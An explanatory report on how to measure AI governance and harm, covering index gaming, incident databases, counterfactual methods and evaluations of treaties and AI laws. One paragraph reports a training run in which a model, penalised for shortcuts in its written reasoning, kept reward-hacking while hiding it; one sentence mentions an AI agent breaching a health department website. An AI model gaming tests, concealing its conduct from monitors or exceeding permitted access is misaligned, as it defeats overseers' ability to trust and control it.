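These cases don't show that the reforms failed, since growth in Morocco might have slowed even more without them. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group tried to estimate the effect statistically, but many apparent links between scores and outcomes disappeared when it controlled for other factors. It also reviewed 103 rigorous studies of the kinds of reform the index rewarded, and 85 per cent found some benefit. Lower entry costs, for example, encourage people to start companies. But no rigorous study linked the index's measures of construction permits or electricity connections to better outcomes.

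Governments changed their laws, and some of the changes probably helped, but a country's rank was a poor guide to which ones. The evaluators recommended that the Bank keep using the index to start conversations with governments, but not to set objectives or monitor progress. They also found that some of the agencies set up to raise a country's rank went on to make useful reforms that the index did not measure, as happened in Morocco. An AI index could have a similar benefit if a government set up an office to improve its score and later used that office to investigate complaints.

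### What an AI index would reward

There is no evidence yet that governments are gaming an AI index. GIRAI is only in its second edition, but anyone can use its published rules to find an easy way to raise a score. A government with no initiatives could run three workshop programmes on each of the 17 policy topics and gain about 16 points (6 ÷ 22 × 60), nearly half the current average score. Making an existing cross-sector framework binding would earn half as much per topic as one more workshop programme. Yet many countries lack binding rules. Where developing countries had a framework, binding rules applied in only 22 per cent of cases, compared with 58 per cent in developed countries.

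AI literacy is the strongest area in the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (GIRAI), with activity in 106 countries. Far fewer have an independent oversight body. Vilas Dhar, who warns in the foreword against treating new frameworks as progress, partly blames funders and campaigners for this gap, because they tend to support work that is easy to measure and that few people oppose. Governments were probably not responding to GIRAI, but an index that awards points for workshops would encourage more workshops.

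AI developers have a related problem when they train models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of shortcuts, such as code written to pass a test without doing the job. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but this did not mean that it took fewer. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts in the written reasoning would have seen a big improvement. Google cites the case to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes there.

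A regulator could make the same mistake by fining companies according to how many incidents they report. Companies would report fewer incidents, and the regulator would know less about what was going wrong. American police did something similar during President Nixon's crackdown on crime, when they left some crimes out of the records and classed others as less serious than they were.

### Defences

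The clearest defence against altered data is to let outsiders check them. Machen and colleagues recommended routine independent audits, written procedures, and keeping draft rankings within the team until they were final. They also suggested giving outside researchers the underlying data. GIRAI already publishes its data, which matters because Canadian and British public money helps fund an index that scores both countries. Nothing suggests that either government has interfered. But GIRAI's statistical audit tested the formula, not whether researchers read particular laws correctly, which needs a separate check.

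Audits do little to stop people from shifting their effort to whatever is measured. One answer is to make the measure harder to prepare for. If a regulator tested hiring software with a new set of invented applications each year, vendors would gain little by tuning their products to last year's set. But changing the test makes results harder to compare across years, and it works less well on AI models that can recognise a test.

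Unannounced changes to an index can also look like manipulation. In the 2020 edition of *Doing Business*, Djankov introduced a planned change to the measure of investor protection early, after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score, although staff normally consulted countries first. The team behind an index can avoid this by announcing in advance how often the questions will change and having an outsider choose the questions at random.

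Using several measures helps most when different people collect them. Russia's government could improve its rank for construction permits, but the Bank also had surveys in which companies described the obstacles they faced. For AI in hiring, a regulator could publish its count of audits alongside a survey of rejected applicants. Surveys can be corrupted too. Campbell expected that if officials used opinion surveys to evaluate local services, political groups would campaign for people to answer in particular ways.

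It also helps to keep some measures out of targets. Campbell noticed that people in Chicago distrusted the city's voting figures, despite elaborate precautions to protect them, but trusted the census, which had few such protections. He thought this was because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while for decades politicians had hardly used the census. A government could likewise pay for a regular survey of people harmed by AI and keep its results out of rankings, budgets and officials' bonuses.

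## Can harms from AI be counted?

The most widely quoted measure of harm from AI is the yearly number of incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that GIRAI's report also cites. Its editors recorded 362 incidents for 2025, the highest number so far and up from 233 for 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Until 2022 the yearly number stayed under 100. These figures depend partly on how much journalists write about AI and how hard the editors look, so they could rise in a year when harm fell. The 55 per cent increase in 2025 therefore doesn't by itself show that AI governance is failing.

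### How the databases work

Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database. Editors decide whether it meets their definition of an incident, which covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. They combine reports of the same event into one numbered entry. Most reports come from the press, though some are public notices from hospitals, city governments or professional bodies. By mid-November 2026 the numbering had reached 1828.

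An entry's number reflects when the editors added it, not when the event happened. The 148 entries they added between May and July 2026 include a wrongful arrest from 2021. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026), who edits the database, attributes this cluster to noticing fake videos around an election there and then searching older local news. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

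These searches also change the totals for past years. GIRAI's report puts the rise in 2025 at 46 per cent and Stanford's figures show 55 per cent, although both use this database. The two teams probably downloaded it at different times.

The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of editors. A commercial service groups more than 150,000 news articles a day into events, and the OECD uses language models to label those that concern AI. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and a hazard as one in which it could plausibly do so. The OECD does not verify the articles. It also changed its labelling method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries since, so comparisons across that date need care.

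In mid-November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database, partly because its criteria for inclusion are broader. Recent hazards include a forecast that AI will eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years. Another is the Norwegian government's decision to restrict new data centres, which the software labelled a hazard because an article about it mentioned possible power shortages. Regulating AI can therefore add to the count.

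Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) use language models to sort entries from the AI Incident Database by cause, type and severity, and have classified 1,600 of them, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. Many people cite the resulting tracker as a third source, but it isn't a separate count, so a rise in the tracker can't confirm a rise in the database.

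### What counts as one incident

Each entry in the AI Incident Database adds one to the total, however much harm was done. Entry 1824 is a Taiwanese romance scam in which a gang allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of about $28 million. Entry 1825 is a crash in which a self-driving bus hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, without injuring anyone.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could count the scandal as one incident or count each family's case separately. The scandal's start date is unclear because nobody knows exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, and its end date is unclear because many of the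 children went into foster care.

The choice of unit can greatly change a trend. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The 2024 entries were both individual suicides. The 2025 entries included six individual cases, three safety tests and three entries that each covered many people, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The researchers estimated that the entries represented 2 harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. From 2024 to 2025, the number of individual cases tripled, the number of entries rose sixfold and the estimated number of conversations rose at least five-thousandfold.

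Some harms never become a distinct event that can be counted. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that dependence on a chatbot builds up slowly and rarely produces anything to report. None of the incidents includes a child's own account, because they all entered the databases through journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms.

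### Reports can rise while harm falls

The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose AI causes 1,000 harms in one year and 800 in the next. The share of harms reported doubles from 10 to 20 per cent, because journalists become more interested in AI and victims learn where to complain. Use of AI also doubles, from one million to two million.

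| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | 1,000 | 800 | −20% |
| Share reported | 10% | 20% | Doubled |
| Reports | 100 | 160 | +60% |
| Uses of AI | 1 million | 2 million | Doubled |
| Reports per million uses | 100 | 80 | −20% |
| Harms per million uses | 1,000 | 400 | −60% |

Reports rise by 60 per cent even though harms fall and each use of AI becomes much safer. Dividing reports by use correctly shows an improvement but understates it, because it doesn't correct for the change in reporting. An analyst who has only the reports can't tell this case from one in which AI became more dangerous.

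The share of AI harms that people report is unknown, but it is probably low and uneven. Incident databases rely on the media, so they overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examined 1,901 incidents. The AI Incident Database has a section for official responses from AI developers and users, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that it has received very few.

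Sean McGregor, who founded the database, blames the law, because a company that writes an honest account of how its product hurt someone may have to give it to the victim's lawyers. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) cites a jury's March 2026 decision to hold Meta and Google liable for social media addiction, with about two thousand similar lawsuits pending.

Disclosing failures can also make a company look worse. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of failures by AI agents, takes more cases from one independent research site than from any other source, and companies with good disclosure programmes appear in it more often. The researchers therefore say that their counts do not estimate how common failures are or how risky a company is.

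Measuring how much AI is used is a separate problem, because AI companies hold most of the data. The OECD has tried dividing incidents by all AI-related news. It reports on its monitor's home page that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news, but in a January presentation it described the share as stable (OECD, 2026). Either result is a useful corrective to the rising totals, but news is a poor proxy for use because a product launch or a fall in share prices can generate articles without adding users.

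*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, compares incidents with use more directly and finds that incidents per unit of use are falling. But the paper cautions that more incidents probably go unreported each year as AI failures become too ordinary to make the news, and this alone could produce the fall.

Surveys of organisations avoid some of these problems. The AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders in 2024 and 2025 whether their organisations had experienced AI incidents, and 8 per cent said yes each year. The AI Incident Database's count rose by more than half over the same period. But incidents may have become more frequent in the organisations that had them, since the share of those with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent. The survey excluded China, and executives may never hear about harm to their customers.

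### When AI's part is unclear

A harm should be counted only if AI helped to cause it, which is often hard to establish even when the harm is perfectly reported. Most titles in the AI Incident Database include a word such as "allegedly" or "reportedly". One entry concerns a patient who had a stroke in 2023 during sinus surgery in which the surgeon used an AI-enabled navigation system. Strokes can also happen in surgery without AI, and a count of incidents doesn't show whether AI contributed to this one.

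Job losses are even harder to count. The OECD's monitor lists the airline Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs as an incident. The plan combined greater use of AI with outsourcing to India, so some of those jobs might have gone abroad without AI. The romance scam in Taiwan presents the same problem, because such scams existed long before voice-changing software. To measure AI's contribution, someone would have to estimate how many of the 20,000 victims would have lost money anyway.

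Some victims, such as rejected job applicants, can't trace the harm to AI. A tool that scores applicants could affect a great many people, but only one of the 148 entries from May to July 2026 concerns this use. It is a lawsuit alleging that Eightfold AI scored job applicants secretly.

Severity ratings also depend on judgement. In a pilot study for MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently used the same reports to rate the harm in ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what would be expected by chance. The sample is very small, but if experts disagree this much, a trend in "serious" incidents may partly reflect who rated them.

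### What the law makes companies report

Mandatory reporting could replace some of the press coverage, but current laws are narrow. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws that specifically require AI incident reports.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
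| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most capable models | Catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A handful of developers of the most capable models | Similar events to California's | January 2027 |

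No Article 73 statistics on high-risk AI systems exist yet, because the duty to report incidents was delayed along with the rest of the high-risk regime. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists incident reporting among that regime's duties, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates.

The public may not see incident reports. Under the EU Act, reports go to national authorities or to the EU's AI Office, and no law requires anyone to combine or publish them. California and New York don't require companies to publish their reports either, though California's emergency services office must send lawmakers an anonymised summary every year from 2027. California's law covers so few companies, and its threshold is so high, that a summary listing no incidents would reveal almost nothing about everyday harm.

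The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* gives a rough idea of how much harm Article 73 could capture. It estimates that 35 per cent of reported incidents involve systems that would be high-risk under the EU Act, and another 3 per cent involve systems that the Act would ban. Most of the remainder would fall outside Article 73 even if every company complied. Many are deepfakes and scams, which the criminals responsible won't report. The estimate is uncertain because EU risk level was the hardest category for language models to classify in the June pilot.

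Other governments may go further. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would create an AI safety regulator with rapid incident reporting, after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website. In the United States, H.R. 9333, introduced in June, would define types of incident and create a path towards federal reporting. McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, because companies already share data on software vulnerabilities. This is politically sensible, but it would leave wrongful refusals and most chatbot harms for later.

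### Better figures for particular harms

Judging a rule on hiring or fraud doesn't require a total of all AI harm. Older methods can measure particular harms without relying on news reports.

| Source | What it measures | Is there a denominator? | Does it show AI's part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud statistics | Cases and losses that victims report to police or banks | The population, but not the number of attempts | Only if someone recognises the AI |
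| Discrimination audits | Differences in how a tool treats matched applicants | Yes, the number of tests | Yes, for the tool under test |
| Medical device reports | Injuries and malfunctions involving a device | No, unless someone adds the number of uses | It identifies the device, but not always the cause |
| Victim surveys | People who say that something happened to them | Yes, the sample | Only if victims can tell |

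Fraud statistics have the advantage of measuring losses in money, so a large scam counts for more than a small one. But they are a weak basis for judging AI rules because a victim may never learn that the caller's voice was cloned. Mengesha and colleagues suggest combining census data with surveys of how often people encounter scams to estimate how many people face voice-clone fraud. This estimate would supply part of the missing denominator.

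A discrimination audit can measure harm without victims coming forward. The auditor submits pairs of applications that are identical except for, say, the applicant's name. Suppose the auditor tests a hiring tool with 2,000 pairs, and the tool shortlists 30 per cent of one group and 25 per cent of the other. The gap is 5 percentage points, and the auditor can repeat the test a year later with new applications. To turn the gap into a count, the auditor needs to know how much employers use the tool. If it processes 400,000 real applications a year from the disadvantaged group, a 5-point gap means about 20,000 fewer places on shortlists.

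Medical device reports concern known products and are backed by a legal duty to report, advantages that most AI harms lack. Even so, a hospital that reports every malfunction can look more dangerous than one that reports none, and a widely used device will collect more reports than a rarely used one. The US Food and Drug Administration therefore cautions against using these reports alone to calculate how often problems occur.

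Victim surveys are the best way to find out how much goes unreported. If 120 people in a random sample of 10,000 lost money to a scam and 30 of them told the police, the police hear of about a quarter of cases. Statisticians can multiply the police figures by four to estimate the total, and repeat the survey to see whether the share has changed. In the example above, a repeat survey would have shown that reporting had doubled.

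Surveys work less well for rare harms such as voice-clone fraud, because of the same sampling error that would affect the SDG figure on discrimination. A larger sample would reduce this error but cost more. Asking victims whether the caller sounded like someone they knew would also produce better answers than asking whether the caller used AI.

### How aviation gets a denominator

Airline safety is measurable because investigators examine almost every serious accident and airlines record every flight for their own purposes. If there are three accidents in 30 million flights one year and four in 60 million in a later year, accidents have increased but the accident rate has fallen by a third.

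The aviation industry also collects confidential reports of mistakes and near misses, which it keeps separate from its accident statistics. McGregor explains that pilots file them because the system exists to prevent repeats, not to punish anyone. The reports help airlines find faults, but they can't be used to calculate how often mistakes happen, since nobody knows how many go unreported. An AI regulator would similarly need compulsory reporting to count the worst harms and protected voluntary reporting to learn from the rest.

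Self-driving cars come closest to aviation in how well their accidents are recorded. California requires every company testing them on public roads to report collisions, and the state also has figures for the miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this record with the AI Incident Database, which had 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. More than half of the months had no incident in the database, and reports arrived on average 170 days late. The paper concluded that statistical models built on the press reports could not establish the risk on their own, though experts could use them alongside other evidence. Anyone can calculate collisions per million miles from the state's figures, although a mile on a motorway is less demanding than a mile in central San Francisco.

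For deepfake fraud, the same researchers had no measure of use equivalent to miles. They estimated use from the number of "stars", or bookmarks, that programmers had given to eight deepfake projects on the software site GitHub, and gave older ones less and less weight. This proxy misses criminals who pay for commercial voice-cloning apps.

Chatbot companies could count harms much better because they already hold the conversations. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends working with the organisations that run AI systems as the most direct way to get denominators. Suppose users ask a company's chatbot for help with thoughts of self-harm in a million conversations a year. An independent auditor could draw 10,000 of them at random, with names removed, and ask clinicians to judge the replies. If 50 were harmful, the estimated rate would be 0.5 per cent, or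 about 5,000 conversations a year. These figures would not depend on journalists hearing about deaths, but the auditor would need legal access to very private conversations, and companies are unlikely to grant it unless a regulator requires it.

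## Can a fall in harm be credited to a law or institution?

Suppose an independent auditor samples a chatbot company's conversations every year, and the share of harmful replies falls by a third after a new law takes effect. Even if the figure is accurate, the law may not have caused the fall. The company may have released a better model for commercial reasons, or people in distress may have moved to a competitor. Crediting the law requires estimating the counterfactual, which here is the share of harmful replies the auditor would have found without the law.

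### Difference-in-differences

Researchers often estimate a law's effect by difference-in-differences. For example, they might measure harm per 100,000 users in two countries before a law starts in one of them, and again two years later.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the law | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| Country without the law | 10 | 19 | +9 |

effect = (after − before, with the law) − (after − before, without it) = (14 − 10) − (19 − 10) = −5

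The law is estimated to have prevented 5 harms per 100,000 users in its second year, or about 1,000 harms if the country has 20 million AI users. Harm there still rose by 40 per cent, so a minister who had promised a fall would have broken the promise.

The change in the first country combines the law's effect with the effects of everything else that happened over the same two years. Subtracting the change in the second country removes those other effects. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) explains this reasoning, though it applies it for a different purpose. The method also works when the countries start from different levels. If the country with the law had gone from 13 to 17, the estimate would still be −5, whereas comparing only the final figures (17 and 19) would give −2.

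Economists used this method long before anyone regulated AI. According to *Certificates without Electrons* (2026), a paper on AI's demand for power, David Card and Alan Krueger used it in 1994 to study minimum wages by comparing employment across American states, and others have used it to evaluate environmental rules on electricity.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that harm would have risen by the same amount in both countries without the law. On that assumption, the first country would also have reached 19. If it would have reached only 13, the law increased harm by 1. Nobody can test the assumption directly, because the law did pass. Researchers instead check whether harm changed by similar amounts in the two countries in earlier years. Economists who found that employment fell by 8 per cent at the startups most exposed to generative AI after ChatGPT's release also checked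 that these startups had not already been diverging from the others. Similar past trends make the assumption more believable, but the trends could still have separated for some other reason in the year the law began.

The estimate also depends on whether researchers compare changes as numbers or as percentages. Suppose the country with the law starts at 20 harms per 100,000 users and ends at 32, while the other again goes from 10 to 19. If harm without the law would have risen by the same number in both countries, the first would have reached 29, so the law added 3 harms per 100,000 users. If it would have risen by the same percentage, the first would have reached 38, so the law prevented 6. Most AI harms are growing quickly from different starting points, so researchers will often face this choice, and the data may not settle it.

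### What goes wrong with AI

AI rules break the method in several ways. The table changes one thing at a time in the first example.

| Problem | What changes in the example | Estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer changes its model worldwide to satisfy the law | Harm reaches 14 in both countries | 0 | −5 |
| Firms comply before the law starts | The first country is already down to 8 when the law begins | −3 | −5 |
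| The country passed the law because harm was rising faster there | It would have reached 22, not 19 | −5 | −8 |
| The law raises the share of harms that people report from half to three-quarters | Recorded harm goes from 5 to 10.5 with the law and from 5 to 9.5 without it | +1 | −5 |

Companies sell largely the same models everywhere, so a law in one country usually affects countries without it. This is already happening between American states with laws on the most capable models. In 2026, Illinois followed California and New York in passing one. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed similar efforts, endorsed the Illinois bill and described the process as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a national standard in practice. If OpenAI is right, a researcher can't use Ohio to find out what would have happened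 in Illinois without the law. The comparison would understate the law's effect, and the better the law worked, the larger the error would be.

Early compliance makes the effect of the EU's AI Act particularly hard to measure. The Act's rules on hiring software start more than three years after it came into force, so a researcher who takes 2027 as the baseline will miss any improvements that vendors made in the meantime. A baseline from before firms could have expected the law would solve this, but few people were collecting data then.

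Governments also tend to regulate where there is a problem. In the table, a law looks weaker than it is because harm was already rising faster in that country. A law can also look stronger than it is if a government passes it after an unusually bad year, such as one with a wave of voice-clone scams, because harm may have fallen the next year anyway.

The small number of independent cases also makes it harder to credit a fall in harm to a law or institution. The EU has 27 member states but one AI Act, so for this purpose they are much closer to one case than to 27. If a new kind of fraud spread through Europe in the year the rules began, it could distort the figures for all of them. The technology may also change between the two measurements. If people in a country used chatbots before the law and AI agents afterwards, the possible harms will have changed too, which can distort a comparison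 with a country that is slower to adopt agents.

Firms may also move harm to another country. Paz's *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) describes companies that spread functions across jurisdictions or split a system into parts so that none reaches a regulatory threshold. Suppose a company moves a risky product from the country with the law to the comparison country, and harm falls by 2 per 100,000 in the first and rises by 2 in the second. If the countries have equally many users, total harm is unchanged, but the difference-in-differences estimate of the law's effect is a reduction of 4 per 100,000. Paz argues that AI rules are too new, and data on them too fragmented, for the kind of analysis possible in education, where universities can follow thousands of students for years.

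### Did the Millennium Development Goals speed anything up?

The comparison problem is worst for global goals, because every country adopts them at once. The Millennium Development Goals, which preceded the SDGs, were eight goals on subjects such as child mortality and poverty. They followed a declaration that the leaders of 189 countries adopted in September 2000, and most had a deadline of 2015.

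The same difficulty arises when a company gives all its staff an order on the same day. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a firm that had ordered its programmers to double their output with AI. The researchers couldn't separate the order's effect from that of any other company-wide change at the time. Instead, they estimated the effect of using AI tools, which programmers had started doing in different months. Countries all adopted the Millennium goals at the same time, so researchers could only ask whether trends changed after 2000.

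Friedman (2013), in *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)*, applied a statistical model to yearly figures for developing countries to find the year between 1992 and 2008, if any, in which each indicator's trend changed. About half the indicators neither sped up nor slowed down. About a third sped up before 2001, too early for the goals to be the cause. Only one, on poor countries' debt payments, sped up in 2001 or later in all four versions of the analysis. Friedman also looked at indicators outside the goals, and nearly all showed no change.

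This is probably because the goals collected campaigns already under way. Governments had set ten-year targets for children's health in 1990, and much of the agenda on maternal health came from a 1994 conference. An AI law that requires what leading companies already do would have a similar history, and an evaluator who didn't look at earlier years would give it too much credit. Friedman allows that the goals may have kept earlier gains going, or helped particular groups of countries, which an analysis of all developing countries could miss.

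In *Change of Pace* (2017), McArthur and Rasmussen extended each country's 1990s trend to 2015 and compared it with what happened. They later estimated in Brookings' *Taking stock (once more) of the Millennium Development Goal era* that 20.9 million to 30.3 million extra lives were saved, about two-thirds of them in sub-Saharan Africa. But the 2017 paper also found that 99 million fewer people had access to improved water in 2015 than the old trends implied, and 169 million more were undernourished.

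The range for lives saved is wide largely because of child deaths. The estimate is 18.7 million children if the researchers extend the average trend from 1990 to 2000, and 9.7 million if they extend the trend from 1996 to 2001. The later baseline nearly halves the estimate because child mortality was already falling faster by the late 1990s, as Friedman also found, so fewer of the lives saved can be credited to the years after 2000.

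McArthur and Rasmussen say they did not test whether the goals caused any of this, and that it's unclear how to represent the goals in a statistical model. The paper discloses that McArthur had managed the UN project that advised on the goals, and its caution is to its credit. Health did best, and it was also the field with major new international institutions and large increases in public money. Someone who credits the goals with saving children's lives would need to explain why the same goals did so little for water. One explanation is that the money may have mattered more than the goals.

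There is better evidence about the SDGs' effects on politics than about their effects on people's lives. A team of 61 scholars reviewed more than 3,000 studies published between 2016 and April 2021, looking for changes in how governments talk, in laws and policies, and in institutions, such as new offices or programmes. They mostly found changes in talk. By then, 176 countries had presented reviews of their progress at the UN, but there was little evidence that governments had moved substantial money towards the goals. Governments tended to pick the goals that fitted what they already wanted to do. Paraguay's "2030" development plan, for instance, dates from 2014, the year before the goals were adopted.

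That review covers only the first six years, and reforms can take longer. But it is a warning for anyone who hopes UN indicators on AI would change how governments behave, because a count of national reviews would have made the SDGs look successful almost everywhere.

### What 82 treaty evaluations found

Treaties should be easier to evaluate than goals, since countries join at different times and some never join. A team that included Steven Hoffman searched for every quantitative study of a treaty's effects, found 224, and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security mostly had no measurable effect.

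Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* reports that, outside trade and finance, the only treaty design choice with the potential to improve results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Provisions for transparency, oversight and complaints were not associated with better results. This is discouraging for AI governance, which relies heavily on published frameworks and reporting. Treaties negotiated by more countries also seemed to have less effect, perhaps because negotiators weaken the text until everyone can accept it.

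These results have limits. The team divided each study's estimate by its statistical uncertainty to put the studies on a common scale. This measures how clearly a study detected an effect, but not how large the effect was. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that a treaty can look ineffective because few people have studied it well. The results also may not apply to most AI rules, which bind companies under national law, where courts and fines already exist.

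It is hard to find a fair comparison for countries that sign a treaty. In the review, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful effects of any treaty, including more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them. If so, conditions in the countries that signed may have been getting worse anyway, and part of the apparent harm may be due to which countries signed rather than the treaty itself.

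Synthetic control is one way to deal with this. The researcher compares the country with a weighted mixture of several others that matched it before it joined the treaty, rather than with a single country. For example, if 60 per cent of country X plus 40 per cent of country Y tracked its vaccination rate for the fifteen years before it joined, the mixture's later rate serves as an estimate of what would have happened without the treaty. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* applied this method to child mortality and vaccination, apparently for the first time with any human rights treaty. The paper notes that an earlier study, using another method, had found a weak benefit for measles vaccination and no significant effect on another vaccine. Results in this field differ by treaty and by method, so a single evaluation of an AI treaty would not settle much.

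The review also found larger effects when researchers measured from a treaty's signature than when they measured from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may change behaviour. That would resemble firms complying with a law early, and it is another reason to collect baseline data while an AI rule is still a draft.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has an impressive record of preventing harm. Under this treaty, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet radiation. Researchers can't compare a protected country with an unprotected one because all countries share one atmosphere, so they use chemistry and physics to calculate what would have happened without the treaty.

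UCAR's *Protecting the ozone layer is delivering vast health benefits* describes the calculation. Scientists start with two emissions scenarios, one with the treaty and one without. A model converts the emissions into ozone levels, the ozone levels into ultraviolet radiation at ground level, and the radiation into cases of skin cancer and cataracts. The results cover people born in the United States between 1890 and 2100, including many not yet born.

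| Comparison | Skin cancers avoided | Skin cancer deaths avoided | Cataracts avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current treaty against no controls | 443 million | 2.3 million | 63 million |
| Current treaty against the original 1987 text | 230 million | 1.3 million | 33 million |

These figures come from *Estimation of Skin and Ocular Damage Avoided in the United States*. More than half of the benefit comes from amendments and adjustments that governments made after 1987. A difference-in-differences study could not have separated the effect of these changes from that of the original treaty, but researchers can model any version of the treaty as the counterfactual.

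Scientists can also check parts of the causal chain. *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements* compared long records from ground instruments with two models' calculations of the "world avoided", in which the treaty never existed. The measurements can confirm that UV radiation did not rise as it would have in that world, but not how much of the ozone-depleting chemicals companies would have produced without the treaty. Such calculations often assume continued strong growth in production. If companies would have given up the chemicals anyway, the treaty's benefit is smaller. Apart from this assumption about people's behaviour, the calculation rests on well-tested science.

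AI governance has nothing like this, and no equation links an audit requirement to the number of people scammers defraud. The nearest equivalent covers only one step between a law and its effect on harm. An auditor could put the same 10,000 requests for help to a chatbot with and without a legally required safeguard, and measure the difference in harmful replies. That would show what the safeguard does, but not whether the company would have added it without the law, or whether users would have gone elsewhere.

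### Studies of AI rules

New York City's hiring law is the AI rule that researchers have examined most directly. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, publish the results and tell applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the audit results and notices of 391 employers. Only 18 employers, fewer than 5 per cent, had published audit results, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*.

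Even that figure is hard to interpret. The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains. An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, may have decided that it doesn't apply, or may not use such tools at all. The law also sets no minimum score, so an employer can comply by publishing an audit that shows severe bias, though other discrimination laws still apply.

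The law may have had an effect that does not show up in the count. Some employers stopped using automated tools even though the city was not enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). This could have reduced wrongful rejections, or increased them if the recruiters who took over were more biased than the software. To find out, researchers would have needed to send matched applications to employers in New York and a similar city before and after July 2023. They might still be able to make a rougher comparison using employers' old hiring records.

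The 18 employers that published audits also can't serve as the treated group in such a study, because employers who volunteer for scrutiny probably differ from the rest. The fair comparison is between all employers subject to the law, whether or not they comply, and employers the law doesn't cover.

A study of American election laws comes closer to a causal test. Between 2019 and 2025, 26 states passed laws that ban deceptive AI-generated content in elections or require it to be labeled. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, collected websites, emails and social media posts from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates and used detection software to estimate how much of the content was AI-generated. They used two-way fixed effects, a version of difference-in-differences for many places and years. This method removes each state's usual level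 and each year's general level, then estimates the remaining change when a state's law takes effect.

The study found no statistically significant overall effect. The estimate was −0.018 on a transformed scale, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.059 to 0.023, so the data are consistent with a small decrease, a smaller increase or no change. Candidates for federal office used somewhat less AI content under a law (−0.035). The estimate for state candidates was similar (−0.026) but too uncertain to rule out zero, so there is too little evidence to conclude that the laws influence only federal candidates.

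The result depends on the study's design. In a different model in the same paper, which compared candidates mainly by their characteristics, those in states with a ban used about 15 per cent more AI content than those in states with no law. This is more likely because some states had more AI content to begin with than because bans backfire.

Gueorguieva and colleagues warn that none of this is evidence that the laws changed candidates' behaviour. The measure is broader than most of the laws, which target "materially deceptive" content, because it includes every campaign biography that someone polished with a chatbot. A state could eliminate fake videos of candidates without changing the measure. The researchers also checked 505 social media posts with images that looked AI-generated and found no labels, but most of those images may not have needed one.

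Other studies are further from harm.

| Rule | What researchers examined | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
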